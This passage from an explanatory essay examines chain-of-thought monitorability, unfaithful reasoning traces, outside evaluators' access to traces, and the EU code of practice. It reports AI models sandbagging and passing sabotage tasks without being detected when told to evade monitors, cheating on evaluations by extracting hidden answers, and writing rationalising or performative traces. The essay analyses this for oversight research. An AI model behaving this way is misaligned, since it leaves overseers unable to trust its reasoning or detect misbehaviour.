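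Summaries can also make a trace look easier to follow than it is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score traces for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow them, and coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Traces that several leading models produced on difficult benchmarks scored highly. Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published the scoring prompt so that others could use it. If the prompt were applied to a summary, the legibility score would reflect how well the summariser writes, so it could be high even if the trace was gibberish. The coverage score would probably be too low, because a summary leaves out steps that the model wrote.

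Some experiments require researchers to edit the trace as well as read it. To test whether a step matters, they cut the trace off at that point, or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes cutting traces at steps that did not seem to reflect how the model was reaching its answer. This left the answer correct, or improved it, more often than cutting the same trace at an ordinary step. Many such steps therefore seem to be narration that the model added after settling on an answer. To repeat this experiment, a researcher must change the trace and make the model continue from it. This is impossible with the companies' encrypted traces, because the API rejects a trace that the caller has altered.

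### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

A hint experiment tests only the influence the researcher planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. It used 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer to one is yes and to the other no. Each model answered every question ten times.

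Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash a pair of questions about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered no, but this time its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Other models instead changed the facts between answers, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

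Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors went in the direction it favoured across similar questions. The second condition is meant to separate a systematic bias towards "yes" or "no" from ordinary mistakes.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
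| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

The base version of Llama was worse than the post-trained one, so post-training can't be the only cause. The lowest rates in the table are too small to rank the models, since 0.04% is two pairs and 0.14% is seven. When the researchers took more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer qualified.

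Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfectly faithful on the paired questions, but it acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The two rates have different denominators. If hints changed 100 answers out of 1,000 and the model acknowledged the hint in 25 of those 100, 75% of the influenced answers would be unfaithful, but only 7.5% of all answers. The paired questions also detect a bias only when it is strong enough to produce contradictory answers.

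Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is the more likely cause, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in a model's internal states before it began to reason. But they allow that rewording a question might instead make a model recall different facts, in which case its trace would accurately report what it recalled.

An outsider could still find such contradictions in a model with hidden traces, because counting them requires only the yes and no answers, but could not tell what caused them. If a model answered no to both questions, only the trace could show whether it had switched arguments, changed its facts, or reasoned correctly and then given the wrong answer.

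### How far open-weight models can stand in

Researchers who need full traces can use open-weight models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, that look for unfaithful traces without planting a hint. The experiments produced many different cases, including some in which the trace did not mention an important part of the model's decision. Open weights also let the researchers test tools that examine the model's internal states, but these tools did no better than a reader who had only the transcript.

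Closed models probably do not always disclose what influenced their answers. Studies by Chen, Young, Arcuschin and their colleagues tested models from many companies, and none of the models always disclosed these influences. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than other models do.

The rates don't carry over from one model to another. Young's ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. (He counts Seed-1.6-Flash as open-weight but lists its size as undisclosed, which is odd because anyone can download an open-weight model.) Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 differed by 15 points. *When Reasoning Traces Become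 Performative* adds that the training method can change which kind of failure is most common while barely changing the overall score.

Estimating GPT-6 Astra's rate from gpt-oss-120b's rate of 84.9% is therefore risky. The two models come from the same company, but training seems to matter most, and outsiders don't know how similar their training was.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI can read Astra's traces and has published some results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it wrote there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer system card, in which OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" and said it held for most output lengths.

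OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's finding about clues that need the trace. OpenAI stressed that most of its evidence came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring.

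According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra's lower monitorability makes this figure harder to interpret. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. The actual distortion is probably smaller than in this example, because OpenAI monitors what a model does as well as its trace, and deleting the wrong files is visible even if the model never wrote about it. But outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement is real without the traces or the monitors' detection rates.

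The overview also suggests that automated monitoring of customers' use of Astra includes the model's reasoning traces, since OpenAI says this monitoring parallels its internal monitoring, which includes them.

Part of the concern about Astra is OpenAI's reported use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times (Fortune, 2026). A model that runs through 100 layers four times can do about 400 steps before it has to write a token, so it needs the trace less. The experts Fortune cites were alarmed mainly by the precedent, and less by Astra's own traces. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

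### Evaluators with permission to read traces

A few outside organisations get more than a summary. METR (2026) had API access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces for its evaluation of the model, so OpenAI can provide traces this way when it chooses to.

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR did not consider either figure reliable. In such cases, a trace may show whether a model knew it was breaking the rules or had misunderstood the task.

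METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and credited OpenAI for not training the model against its trace. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported fewer flags and lower monitorability for Astra. METR said a normal evaluation before release can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

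As conditions of this access, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR said that the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on LessWrong that the published version of METR's earlier report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's traces, but that this had not affected the conclusions either.

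METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its work on DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. Nobody had to approve those reports, and anyone can check them by running the same models.

### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could make such access more regular. The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies can also comply in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later.

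The code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers only the most advanced models. Under the chapter, teams that evaluate a model for serious risks should get adequate access, including, as appropriate, to "model activations, gradients, logits (or other forms of raw model outputs), chains-of-thought". The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators.

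After a model goes on sale, a company that signs the code also promises to give enough outside evaluators "adequate free access" to it and to its chains of thought, "if available". The more natural reading of "if available" is "if the model produces a trace", because the same part of the code names hidden chains of thought as something a company may need to monitor. A company might still argue that a hidden trace isn't available.

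These terms give evaluators more protection when they publish their findings than METR's agreement with OpenAI does. Under them, the company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, and its disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The exceptions are broad, however. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, give or take small differences. It can also skip outside evaluation before release if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. The company also chooses the evaluators, though it has to publish its criteria for access after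 release. A doctoral student with an API key would therefore gain nothing unless a company accepted their application.

### Would visible traces become less honest?

Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that companies show traces to users, who could report problems. They made no recommendation either way, because companies that show traces might train their models to write ones that "look safe". Such training could hide misbehaviour, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

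Training can also change traces indirectly. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its traces, they may rate an answer lower because its trace is unpleasant, and the model may learn to write more pleasant traces even though nobody rated the traces themselves. A company can prevent this by hiding traces from its raters, whether or not it shows them to customers.

There is little evidence that hiding traces keeps them monitorable. OpenAI has never shown customers the raw traces of its commercial models and says that preserving monitorability is a core goal, but Astra's monitorability still decreased. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, whose traces anyone can read, acknowledged more hints than any other model in Young's test. Neither case is conclusive, because Astra's monitorability might have decreased even more with public traces, and acknowledging hints is only one part of monitorability.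 But hiding traces clearly isn't enough to preserve monitorability, and visible traces can still be informative.

When companies hide reasoning traces, nobody outside can check what they say about their own models. OpenAI volunteered an unfavourable result about Astra, which makes its account more credible. A company with a worse result and more to lose might not publish it, or might choose a measure on which its model did well. Korbak and colleagues want developers to agree on standard measures of monitorability and publish the scores with each new model. Customers can't reproduce such a score from summaries, so evaluators who can read the traces and publish without the company's approval would need to confirm it.
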